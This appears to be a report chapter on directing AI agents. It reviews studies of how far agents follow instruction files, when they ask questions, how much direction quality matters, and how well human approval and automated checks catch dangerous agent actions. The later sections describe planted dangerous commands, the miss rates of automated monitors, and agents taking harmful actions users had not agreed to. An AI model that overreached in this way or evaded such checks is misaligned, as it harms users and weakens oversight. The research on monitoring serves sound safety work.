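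Where the company does split a case, the easiest protection is probably to have the orchestrator agent copy the reason and the limits word for word into every instruction. The manager should also read a few of the instructions it has written, because there may be no other sign of a problem. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without any error signal.

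### Whether agents follow written instructions

Software developers write standing briefs for their agents in *agent context files*, which are text files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that an agent loads at the start of each session. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) checked how often agents followed these files in public software projects.

They started with 621 versions of these files from projects that used GitHub Copilot, Claude Code or OpenAI Codex. A language model extracted 14,902 possible instructions, of which 6,552 were explicit, described a concrete action and would leave a visible trace in the files an agent changed. A second model then wrote small programs to test for each trace. The researchers kept a program only if it passed at least two trial cases and largely agreed with a separately written program. They ran the programs on real changes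 made by agents. Only 2,053 instructions had both a working program and at least one change to which the instruction applied.

On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8 per cent of the changes where it applied. But they followed 54.4 per cent of the instructions every time, 37.3 per cent never, and only 8.3 per cent some of the time. This is partly because about a quarter of the instructions applied to a single change, so they could score only 0 or 100 per cent. Even among instructions that applied to at least five changes, though, agents followed 86.2 per cent either every time or never. A manager who sees an agent follow three instructions therefore learns little about whether it will follow a fourth.

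Agents followed instructions about how to write code more often than instructions about testing it (63.6 against 49.2 per cent). Copilot followed instructions more often than Claude Code (66.0 against 52.2 per cent), but some of the gap may be because the projects using each agent gave different instructions.

These figures are rough. One of the researchers read 94 of the checking programs and found that only 71.3 per cent tested their instruction correctly. Some were too strict, for instance because they treated an example in the file as a requirement. Many others tended to report success when they found nothing to check, so the errors could make compliance look either lower or higher than it was. Voria and colleagues also didn't compare these agents with agents that lacked the instruction, so some of the compliance may be what the agents would have done anyway. The method can't assess an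 instruction such as "run the tests before you finish", because running the tests may leave no trace in the files.

They advise writing each rule as a command for one concrete action, without qualifiers such as "when appropriate". They also prefer rules that somebody can check from the result. In the invoice brief, "to within $5" can be checked this way, unlike "a slow answer is better than a rude one", which is meant to explain the goal and would be hard to turn into a rule.

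If more than a third of the rules that researchers could check had no visible effect, the company shouldn't rely on a sentence in the brief to stop an agent from paying more than the purchase order allows. It should build that limit into the payment software and keep the sentence to explain it.

### When a question is worth asking

An agent that reaches a gap in the brief can guess or ask. It should ask when

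chance of a wrong guess × cost of rework > cost of interrupting

Suppose an agent is summarising the year's disputed bills and doesn't know whether the manager wants them grouped by supplier or by department. It has a 30 per cent chance of choosing wrongly, and redoing the work would take two hours. The expected loss is 36 minutes, so the agent should ask if the question would take five minutes of the manager's time. Now suppose the agent doesn't know which of two date formats to use. It has a 2 per cent chance of choosing wrongly, and a mistake would waste 20 minutes. The expected loss is 24 seconds, so the agent should pick a format, carry on and record what it assumed.

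Under this rule, if a wrong guess would waste two hours, a five-minute question is worth asking whenever the chance of guessing wrong is above about 4 per cent. If only 20 minutes would be wasted, that chance must be above 25 per cent.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a more general version based on decision theory. The agent works out the best action for each answer it might get and the result it expects from that action. It averages these results, weighted by how likely each answer is, and subtracts the result it expects from acting now. The difference is the value of the question, and the agent should ask only if that value exceeds the burden on the user. If the answer would certainly reveal the right choice, this reduces to the simple rule above. If no possible answer would change what the agent does, the question has no value, however uncertain the agent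 is.

Dong and colleagues tested this method on guessing an animal, diagnosing an illness from a patient's conversation with a doctor, choosing flights, and shopping from incomplete requests. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative was to ask whenever the model's confidence fell below a set level, which ignores how serious a mistake would be. But the researchers chose the penalty for asking a question themselves and did not measure how much questions burden busy people. They used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced.

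The method depends on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty, which may be wrong. The manager therefore has good reason to describe the situations in which the agent should ask a question, as the full invoice brief does, and to rely on the agent's estimate only where a mistake would do little harm. An agent can notice that a supplier disputes the figures without knowing how likely it is to be wrong.

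A small uncertainty can also matter a lot if it repeats. Suppose the agent has a 2 per cent chance of misunderstanding how to treat delivery charges, and correcting one invoice would take 20 minutes. For one invoice, the agent should go ahead without asking. If the same misunderstanding would affect 200 invoices, the expected loss is 80 minutes, which a single five-minute question would prevent. Under the invoice brief, agents therefore ask when one uncertainty affects ten or more invoices, although the break-even point at these figures is nearer 13.

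When nobody can undo a mistake, the right measure is the possible loss, not the rework. For a bank change, that is everything the company could lose, so a question is worth asking even when a mistake is unlikely. The downside of interrupting someone includes any delay to other agents waiting for an answer.

If the agent records its assumptions, the manager can find and correct wrong guesses early. A useful entry briefly gives the assumption, the reason for it and the invoices it affects, such as "Left out a $6 delivery charge because it is not on the order, invoice 4471." The agent should leave out choices the manager would never want to change, because they would make the important ones hard to find.

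### Whether agents do ask

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action, such as moving a file to the trash. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. An agent that lacks a fact might ask "Which of the two reports do you mean?", but it may need to ask "May I delete this permanently?" even when it knows every fact. The rule about wrong guesses mostly concerns facts, so a brief also has to cover permission.

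Most of the scenarios come in matched pairs that differ in one respect, for example whether the agent can undo the action. Each model judged every scenario five times. Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks with simulated tools, which always included a way to ask the user a question. Every model stopped to ask less often when it had to act than when it judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5 per cent of its judgements but asked in only 4.2 per cent of the tasks. For Gemini 3.6 Flash the figures were 40.0 and 6.7 per cent.

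The experiment can't show what caused the drop, because several things changed at once. In the tasks, the model had to come up with the action itself, and nothing mentioned permission. Perhaps seeing an action written out as a proposal makes a model more cautious. Whatever the cause, a company that wants to know whether an agent will ask permission should watch it work, since its answers about hypothetical cases are likely to make it look more careful than it is.

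A crude policy can also score well on such questions. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a simple rule that looked for certain words and phrases. It agreed with the human labels on 69.1 per cent of the scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten models. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs, so the features that should have mattered usually had no effect on it.

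The models themselves acted 78 to 100 percentage points less often when the user had not asked for the action, and 17 to 63 points less often when the action was irreversible. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference, which matters for an agent that emails suppliers. Each comparison rests on 12 pairs built from three kinds of situation, so the results may not hold for other work.

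The answers people give matter too. When a model asked a simple permission question, a fixed reply of "Yes, go ahead with that action" led it to act 97.5 per cent of the time. The same reply led it to act for only 65 per cent of questions that offered an alternative and a third of those about timing. A manager whose screen has only an "approve" button can't properly answer a question like "Should I send this today or wait for the corrected invoice?"

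Pochampally's scenarios are synthetic, and the labels come from three computer science students who often disagreed about whether the agent should act. The results therefore don't measure how often agents overstep in real work or what most users would want.

When the correct decision followed from a written rule, the three models tested on this were right at least 97.3 per cent of the time. That is much higher than the 59.8 per cent for context files, but the two tasks were very different. Pochampally's models had a short policy and one decision to make. The coding agents had files with a median length of 638 words and other work to do, and the checking programs made mistakes. The contrast suggests, but doesn't prove, that an agent is more likely to follow a rule it sees at the step where the rule applies. The orchestrator agent could therefore put the rule about phone numbers in the records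 agent's instructions for that task, as well as in the general brief.

### Several agents with questions for one person

The simple rule assigns a fixed penalty to interrupting a person, but the penalty depends on which other agents are waiting. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person. Each agent lacks one piece of information. In each period, it can search old records for that information, work on other parts of its task, or wait. It can also send the person a question at any point. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. After asking, an agent can keep searching, and it withdraws its question if it finds the answer first. The aim is to minimize the total penalty from delays, searches and questions.

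In this model, an agent with other work to do may be right to ask sooner. Suppose an agent comparing suppliers doesn't know the latest acceptable delivery date. If it still has to calculate delivery costs, it should ask at once and do that while it waits. If it has nothing else to do, it should check earlier orders first. In one worked case, the chance that the person had to answer rose from 50 to 75 per cent when the agent was given a unit of other work. Letting agents withdraw questions had the same effect in that case and still lowered the total cost slightly. An agent that asks more often may therefore be using the manager's time well.

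Which question a person should answer first depends on what other questions are waiting. In one example, task A is urgent, but there is a 75 per cent chance that its answer is in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its answer is probably not in the records. If those are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a task C, which is the least urgent but which only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for C. A score that rates each question separately cannot produce both orders. The wrong order here raises the total cost by less than 1 per cent with two tasks and by about 4 per cent with three.

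Wang, Liu and Wang propose a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, it came within 0.07 per cent of the lowest possible cost on average, and it cost 18 to 31 per cent less than three simple rules, such as always asking. They also tested it with AI agents that chose suppliers and a scripted person who answered their questions. Compared with a version that ignored the other tasks, it saved the most when the person was rarely available and searching was expensive. The saving averaged 11.2 per cent, but it varied so much across the ten trials that it could easily be luck. When the person was always available and searching was expensive, there was no difference.

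The model leaves out the main choice in the simple rule, whether to ask or to proceed and record an assumption. Its agents never act on a guess, so it can't show when proceeding would be better. It also assumes that every answer is correct and that the system has good estimates of how likely a search is to succeed. It still supports some modest changes at the invoice company. The agents could keep working after they ask and withdraw questions they have solved, and the manager could see all the agents' waiting questions in one list.

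### Guidance at the start or on request

A manager who puts every piece of advice into the brief to prevent questions may get worse results than one who lets the agent ask for help. The best direct comparison comes from robotics. In *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), a coding agent wrote a program that made a robot plug in a charger, and improved it by trying it on the robot. In one condition, the agent received all its guidance at the outset, as written advice and demonstrations in which a person moved the robot's arms through the task. In the other, it could request the same kinds of help at any time, including before its first attempt. When the finished programs ran without help, the one written with guidance on request succeeded in 26 of 30 trials, and the one written with guidance at the outset succeeded in 16 of 30. Guidance on request also cut development time from 7.2 to 3.7 hours.

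This is probably because an agent can request a demonstration of the movement that has just failed, while a person giving advice early has to anticipate the difficulty. But each condition had only one development run, so the 30 trials show that one program was better than the other, not that the method would produce better programs every time. The research also covered only one task, and the comparison did not account for the person's time, which is the main constraint when someone supervises several agents.

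It also doesn't support a shorter brief. Both agents had the same task instruction from the start, and they differed in when they received help with how to do it. For the accounts manager, that suggests settling planning decisions in advance, such as the goal, the limits and the test of completion, and giving much of the advice on execution when an agent needs it. Notes on how each supplier formats its invoices could sit in a folder that agents consult when a bill confuses them. The rule about bank accounts has to be in the brief from the start, because an agent that doesn't know about the danger has no reason to ask.

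## How much the quality of direction changes the result

Writing the brief and answering the agents' questions take up part of the accounts manager's day. The usual argument for spending that time is that an AI team's output is only as good as the direction it gets. That slogan combines three claims, which need different evidence:

- *Direction matters.* The same agents do better work with better instructions, whoever or whatever wrote them.
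- *Human direction matters.* A person's instructions achieve something that an AI model's would not.
- *Expert human direction matters.* Someone who knows the work gets more out of the agents than someone who doesn't.

A company that accepts only that direction matters could let an agent write the brief.

### Changing only the instructions

A clean way to test whether direction matters is to keep the agent and its tasks the same and change only what the agent reads beforehand. Shepard and Albrecht (2026) did this with coding agents' context files in *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*. Their agent, built on a fairly small Qwen model, tried to fix 500 real bugs in 12 public software projects. A fix counted if it passed the project's own tests.

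The agent worked with no guidance, with a basic file, or with a refined one. No person wrote either file. The basic file described how the project's code was organised and gave general advice, such as reproducing a failure before editing anything. To refine this file, the model invented ten practice bugs for the project, tried to fix each one, judged its own attempts, and edited the file to address their shortcomings. It repeated this for three to five rounds. The edits replaced general advice with specific instructions, such as which file to trace when a bug involved a certain kind of database table.

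Over four runs, the agent fixed an average of 25.5 per cent of the bugs with no guidance, 28.3 per cent with the basic file and 33.0 per cent with the refined one. The order was the same in every run. The refined file raised the share of fixes that the tests could evaluate to 56.2 per cent, from 41.7 per cent with no guidance. In all three conditions, about 59 per cent of the fixes that the tests could evaluate were correct, so the guidance did not make the fixes themselves better. Shepard and Albrecht think the refined file mostly helped the agent find the right place to work, but they have not tested this directly.

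A second small model, Nemotron, responded very differently.

| Guidance | Qwen, bugs fixed | Nemotron, bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 28.4% |
| Basic file | 28.3% | 24.6% |
| File refined by the same model | 33.0% | 27.0% |
| File refined by Qwen | 33.0% | 13.2% |

The detailed instructions helped Qwen but cut Nemotron's success by more than half. Nemotron tended to write out what it would do instead of doing it. Nemotron's figures come from a single run, but the drop is far larger than the differences between Qwen's runs.

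Good guidance can also require more steps than the agent is allowed. When Qwen could take only 50 steps per bug instead of 200, it did worse with the refined file than with the basic one (23.4 against 29.8 per cent), perhaps because it ran out of steps while following the longer procedure. The refined files were also 63 per cent longer on average, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of better content from that of more text. Both models were small and had little room for working material, so the effects may differ in size on leading systems.

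Outside programming, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes an experiment in which people wrote prompts for agents that negotiated on their behalf. The results varied more than when people negotiated with each other, so using similar agents did not even out the differences between the people directing them.

### When a model does the directing

A model wrote the improved instructions in the bug-fixing experiment, and a model can also direct another one throughout a job. *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (Liu, 2026) paired an expensive model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a cheap one, GPT-5-mini. The expensive model read the bug report, sent the cheap one to look for information, wrote a plan and reviewed the result. Only the cheap model could read and change the project's files.

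On 200 bugs, GPT-5-mini fixed 51 per cent alone and 62 per cent when Sonnet, rather than a person, directed it. Sonnet alone fixed 60 per cent. When Sonnet only reviewed GPT-5-mini's attempts, without planning or directing the search for information, the pair fixed 53 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from the direction given before the fix.

Liu also concludes that direction works only if the director is more capable than the worker. On a smaller set of 50 bugs, GPT-5-mini fixed 42 per cent when directed by another copy of itself and 44 per cent alone. That is a difference of one bug, and Liu warns that identical set-ups can differ by 10 percentage points on small sets. The result gives no sign that a weak director helps, but it doesn't show that one does harm. By Liu's estimate, the directed set-up used about five times as many tokens.

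One of Liu's bugs contradicts the slogan. While working on it, GPT-5-mini discovered that the fix needed a setting missing from Sonnet's plan, and it fixed the bug by adding that setting. An agent can do better than its instructions when it discovers during the work what they left out.

People still had an important part in these experiments, because they had written the bug reports and the tests that defined success. The models then directed the search for a fix.

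In *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding*, Hu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison of people and a model as directors. Each director, either a person or GPT-5, tried to recreate a picture of an animal by telling a separate instance of GPT-5 what drawing code to write. In each of 15 rounds, the director compared the latest drawing with the previous one, kept the better one and gave an instruction for improving it. Other people then rated how closely each drawing resembled the original.

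After the first round, people and GPT-5 had done about equally well as directors. The drawings that people directed then improved by 23.4 per cent, while those that GPT-5 directed got worse. People's instructions averaged 18 words and usually asked for a particular change. GPT-5's averaged 755 words and described the animal in great detail. Limiting GPT-5 to 10, 20 or 30 words did not solve the problem. When people and GPT-5 shared the directing, the drawings were better when people led more of the rounds, but none of these mixed arrangements improved from round to round.

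The task suited people without programming expertise, so the result supports human direction but doesn't show that the human must be an expert. People may have had an advantage, though, because the pictures were meant to look right to other people. GPT-5's ratings showed no overall difference between the two sets of drawings. Hu and colleagues found that the best way to share the work was for people to give the instructions and the model to choose between versions.

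The two experiments are compatible if a person's direction helps most when the person knows or perceives something the agent can't easily find out. A model can get most of what it needs to direct a bug fix from a bug report and a set of tests, but it can't easily judge whether a drawing looks like a tiger to a person. In the invoice company, an agent could probably direct the search for a missing purchase order well, but it would need to be told how much a supplier's goodwill is worth to the company.

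### How people steer agents at work

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is the largest study of how people divide decisions with agents. It covers about 400,000 sessions that about 235,000 people had with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions, classified each as planning or execution, and attributed it to the user or the agent. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions.

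A typical session had about four exchanges, and each prompt led to around ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command. The agent took about eight actions per prompt when users made more than 80 per cent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when the agent made more than 80 per cent of the planning decisions.

The 70 per cent figure describes what people do, which may not be what they should do. It also counts every decision equally, although choosing which customers a program will serve can matter more than fifty choices about file names. It leaves out sessions in which nobody was conversing with the agent, which Anthropic says make up a substantial share of activity. People probably make fewer of the planning decisions in those sessions.

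*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects coding sessions that developers agreed to publish. The collection, first released in April 2026, had almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 prompts by September. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or pushed back on its work in about half of all turns, while the agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3 per cent.

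The most common type of user kept the same goal throughout and corrected details of the agent's work. So although agents made most of the execution decisions in Anthropic's data, users often object to those decisions afterwards. They also intervene before execution starts. In 14.7 per cent of the turns that users interrupted, the agent's last action was finishing its plan, which makes up only 0.1 per cent of agents' actions overall.

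Pushback is an imperfect measure of how often agents go wrong. Baumann and colleagues' definition includes a user changing the requirements halfway through. The model that labelled prompts as pushback or not agreed with human labels in 79 of 100 checked cases. The users had chosen to install a new logging tool, and about 16 per cent of the sessions came from its maker's own project. Developers who abandoned a session without saving any code may not appear in the data.

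In sessions where the person and the agent both wrote code, the median computing cost per 100 lines that developers kept was $0.92, compared with $2.71 when the agent wrote almost everything, not counting the person's time. An automatic checker also found about a third as many new security weaknesses per line in the code from sessions where both wrote code. This fits the view that human involvement helps, but developers may give agents different work when they leave almost all the coding to them.

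### Whether the director's expertise matters

Anthropic's study also compares how sessions end, which is the most-cited kind of evidence for expert direction. A Claude model rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely users framed their directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent more often than it corrected them. Because the rating was specific to the task, an experienced engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner, while an accountant who couldn't program but knew exactly which rules a reconciliation script had to enforce would count as an expert.

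Another classifier judged whether users had achieved what they set out to do. A session counted as a "verified success" only if there was also hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the task, or the user's explicit confirmation. Verified success occurred in 15 per cent of novice sessions and 28 to 33 per cent of sessions at the intermediate level or above. At least partial success occurred in 77 per cent of novice sessions and 91 to 92 per cent of those at the intermediate level or above. On both measures, most of the gain came between novice and intermediate.

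Experts also got more work from each prompt. An expert's prompt set off about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, against five actions and 600 words for a novice's. When sessions ran into trouble, experts reached verified success 15 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for novices. Novices gave up without any code in 19 per cent of these sessions, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. However, the experts' troubled sessions involved work worth about twice as much, so the two groups were probably stuck on different problems.

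A programming background mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for people in other occupations. The ten largest occupational groups were all within seven percentage points of the software group. Managers did slightly better than software workers, which might reflect skill at delegating, but Anthropic notes that managers may be more likely to tell the agent that they got what they wanted.

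The main weakness is that a model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript. If a user asks the agent to run the tests, the request can raise the user's expertise rating, and passing tests then count as evidence of success. Some of the gap in verified success may therefore come from experts asking for proof more often. The gap in partial success doesn't depend on hard evidence, but it still depends on the model's interpretation of the conversation.

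Such readings are hard to check. When Baumann and colleagues had two people rate the success of the same 90 coding sessions from 0 to 100, their agreement was moderate (0.50, where 1 is perfect). Anthropic compared its classifiers with automatic records and a stronger model, and they agreed on most sessions. It did not know whether anyone later used the work, and its researchers do not read individual transcripts, to protect users' privacy.

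The bias could also run the other way, because novices may not notice an agent's failures. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used models to label about 27,000 ChatGPT conversations, which were with a chatbot rather than an agent. Signs of failure appeared in 64 per cent of the most skilled users' conversations and 24 per cent of the least skilled users', partly because the skilled users attempted harder tasks. But only 22 per cent of the most skilled users' failures were invisible, meaning that the conversation seemed to end well although the answer fell short, compared with 86 per cent for the least skilled.

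If novices using agents accept bad work in the same way, their true success rate is lower than Anthropic's figures suggest, and expertise matters more. But Potts and Sudhof's result is also partly circular, because passive acceptance was the strongest sign of low skill in their labels, and a failure becomes invisible when the user accepts a wrong answer without complaint.

Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, subject and month, and separated software workers from others. That removes some of the obvious differences between novices and experts, but experts may still pick tasks they know the agent can do. Giving both groups the same tasks would be a better test. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it benefits from the finding that people in any profession can use the product, but it has less to gain from the finding that novices get much less from it.

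The evidence moderately supports having someone competent direct the agents, but gives little support for paying extra for the best expert available. For the invoice company, an accounts manager with a few years' experience is a better choice than a programmer who has never handled a supplier dispute.

### Leading agents and leading people

Some people might also be better at directing than others, regardless of how much they know about the subject. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) tested whether this skill is the same with agents as with people in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*. They registered their predictions before collecting the data, which makes it harder to present a lucky result as one they had predicted.

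Each of 249 leaders solved six puzzles with teams of three people and six with teams of three AI agents, built on GPT-4o. The puzzles were what psychologists call *hidden profiles*, in which nobody has enough information to find the answer alone. In one, the team had to identify a rare fish and the virus that infected it. Every member received eight clues, four shared with the whole team and four private. Some clues ruled out an answer, and others were irrelevant. The leader asked questions to draw out the useful clues, then divided 100 points of confidence among five possible answers.

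Because the researchers assigned leaders to several human teams at random, they could estimate how much each leader added. Leaders who did well with people also did well with agents. The correlation was 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match, after correcting for measurement error, since six puzzles give only a rough score. Without that correction it was 0.67. When the researchers also allowed for typing speed, reasoning ability and skill at solving such puzzles alone, the corrected correlation was 0.69.

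A good leader, one standard deviation above average, solved 53 per cent of the problems, while a leader equally far below average solved 10 per cent. According to a chart in NBER's *Leadership Skills* (2025), a summary of the research, replacing an average leader with a good one had about the same effect on agent teams as on human teams. Good leaders of both kinds of team asked more questions and had more back-and-forth, but didn't use more words. Expressing positive emotion was linked to success in human teams, but much less clearly in agent teams.

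The experiment doesn't show that an AI team needs a human leader, because it had no leaderless teams for comparison. Followers could talk only to the leader, and only the leader could answer, so a poor leader was bound to ruin the result. If the agents had been able to share their clues with each other, they might have solved the puzzles without a leader. The finding that leaders accounted for more than half of the variation in team performance is therefore partly a result of the rules.

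The agents' job was also much simpler than in most agentic workflows. They answered questions about their clues but did not use tools, take actions or work unsupervised. The result is still useful to a company choosing between two candidates for the orchestrator's job who know invoices equally well. The one who asks colleagues good questions is probably the better choice, and a short test with agents would be a cheap way to check. Testing a leader cost the researchers $23 with agents and $114 with people.

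### Whether better models need less direction

Direction might matter less as models improve. Liu's results suggest this, because on the bugs tested, Sonnet working alone did about as well as a weaker model directed by Sonnet. But Liu didn't give Sonnet a director, so the experiment can't show whether a stronger model gains less from direction than a weaker one.

Evidence from real use is mixed. In SWE-chat, users interrupted and pushed back, and agents asked questions, at fairly stable rates from January to September 2026. Over about the same period, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote almost all the code rose from under 20 per cent to over 50 per cent. People may hand over larger jobs as agents improve, and so find just as much to correct. Developers also kept more of the agents' code in the September collection than in the April one (59.4 against 44.3 per cent), but the mix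 of projects and agents had changed too.

Anthropic found that success rates rose over the seven months it studied, both for software workers and for other users. The gap between the two groups in code-producing sessions stayed at about five percentage points. Anthropic suggests watching whether expertise becomes less of an advantage, which would be a sign that models had begun to supply the judgement users now bring.

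A company can look for the same sign in its own work. Suppose it has questions about 200 invoices a month. It could give the agents the short brief for a random half and the full brief for the rest, and hold each payment until a clerk who doesn't know which brief was used has checked it. If the agents got 30 per cent wrong with the short brief and 15 per cent with the full one, a month would probably be enough to notice the difference. If the error rates were 15 and 10 per cent, the test would need about seven months, and the company might well have switched to a different AI model by then.

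## Where to require approval while the agents work

However good the brief, agents will sometimes start to do something the accounts manager would have forbidden. The manager can guard against this in four ways: approving the agents' plan, approving individual actions, watching the work and interrupting it, or setting limits in advance that software enforces. There is more evidence that people do badly at approving every action than at any of the other three, although it looks like the safest choice because nothing happens without a person's consent.

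### What a person can stop, and when

| Place for judgement | What the person sees | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the plan | The intended steps, before work starts | A misunderstood goal or a poor approach | Slips in carrying out the plan, and steps the agent adds later |
| Approving each action | One step at a time | A single harmful step | Anything the person approves without reading |
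| Watching and interrupting | The work as it happens | Work that drifts in the wrong direction | Anything faster than the person's reactions |
| Limits set in advance | Nothing at the time | Every step the limit covers | Harm that nobody foresaw, and harm within the limits |

Suppose the payment agent enters 1,000 boxes of paper instead of 100. Approving the plan can't prevent this mistake, because the agent makes it later. A manager asked to approve the payment could catch it by reading the figure, and someone watching the agent might spot it in time. A limit in the payment software would reject any amount above the purchase order, even when no one is watching.

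The four also differ in how often they need a person's attention. Approving plans takes time on every job, approving actions at every step, and watching for as long as the agents run. A limit takes time when someone sets it and whenever a legitimate case needs an exception.

### Why people stop reading requests

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to a later figure from August 2026. Anthropic describes the problem as *approval fatigue*, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve.

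A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because if 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a careful reader will approve 97 too. But when harmful requests are rare, people have very little reason to read. Suppose an agent sends 100 requests a day, and one in 1,000 would do serious harm. Someone who approves everything unread makes the right choice 99.9 per cent of the time. Reading each request for 20 seconds would take 33 minutes a day. A harmful request would arrive about once every ten working days, so the reader would spend about five and a half hours for each chance to stop one. Until a harmful request arrives, careful reading takes longer and gives the same results as approving everything unread.

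*From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of developers, cites research on two further causes. People pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, and they monitor automation less closely when they are busy with something else. Both apply to someone who handles an agent's requests while doing other work.

Many people turn off approval requests. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a request, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all requests turned off. If a company requires too many approvals, people may therefore turn off the few important requests along with the rest.

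### A trial with planted commands

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Code would, by default, stop asking for each permission on its individual and team plans. Instead, an AI model would check the agent's actions and block the risky ones. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with the largest test so far of how well people judge which actions to approve.

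A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew the vendor was evaluating them but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with what its automated check did with the same commands.

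The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), while the check blocked 937 (89 per cent). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused only six that the check allowed.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

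The automated check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone, a rise of 0.6 percentage points. A company that already has the check would gain almost nothing by adding approvers like these testers, while a company that has only the approvers would gain 76 points by adding the check.

The testers caught 5 per cent of the commands the check missed and 15 per cent of those it blocked, as one would expect if some commands are hard for everyone to recognise. Six is a small number, so the exact gap is uncertain. But a company deciding whether a person behind an automated check is worth the cost should use that person's catch rate on what the check lets through, which here is 5 per cent, not 13.6.

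Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more requests. The automated check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare people who saw it early with people who saw it late. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomised when each command appeared. If it didn't, the two groups may have differed in other ways.

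Fatigue is only part of the explanation, because even early in a session people approved about five in six dangerous commands. Fewer requests should help, but would not be enough to make these testers good approvers.

### How far to trust the trial

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result when it made that product the default. The testers had no project of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, which probably made them easier for the automated check to catch. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or the check refused safe commands in the trial, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent.

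Anthropic had earlier measured false alarms on its own employees' work. A fast filter screened each action and passed suspicious ones to a slower stage that reasoned about them. The filter alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6 per cent of 52 real cases of the agent overreaching. Together, the two stages blocked only 0.4 per cent of the ordinary actions but missed 17 per cent of the overreaches. Anthropic accepted more misses to get far fewer interruptions, which is reasonable for editing code but perhaps not for moving money.

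In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the automated check identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some work has not agreed to let it overwrite the work's history. An independent test from April 2026 also found more misses when tasks were ambiguous. A brief that states exactly what agents may do should therefore help the check as well as the agents.

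Weaker evidence from real use supports the trial's result. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. Among flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent under the automated check. But users chose their own mode, and flagged sessions are not typical.

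The programmer Simon Willison, who often writes about the security of AI agents, agreed with the main finding that asking people to click "OK" every few steps would not make them safe. But in Willison (2026), *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, he noted that the check still let 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims. He preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

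In the same post that reported the trial, Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems. The trial's catch rate of 13.6 per cent does not contradict this advice, because the testers met the dangerous command as one request among many while they were trying to get something else done. The trial did not measure how well people do when they sit down to examine a single important change. Anthropic concedes in its earlier account that the automated check is "arguably a regression" for anyone who already reads every request carefully.

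### Careful reviewers also approve actions unread

Developers working on their own projects have more to lose than paid testers, but many still approve agent actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven kinds of action, from using the internet to reading passwords and running destructive commands. Of these developers, 64 per cent said they often approved at least one kind without close review.

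Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved some kind of action without close review. The figure for the others was 67 per cent, and the gap could easily be due to chance. This habit matters because an action can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. This is a reason to doubt that training on the risks would change how employees handle approval requests.

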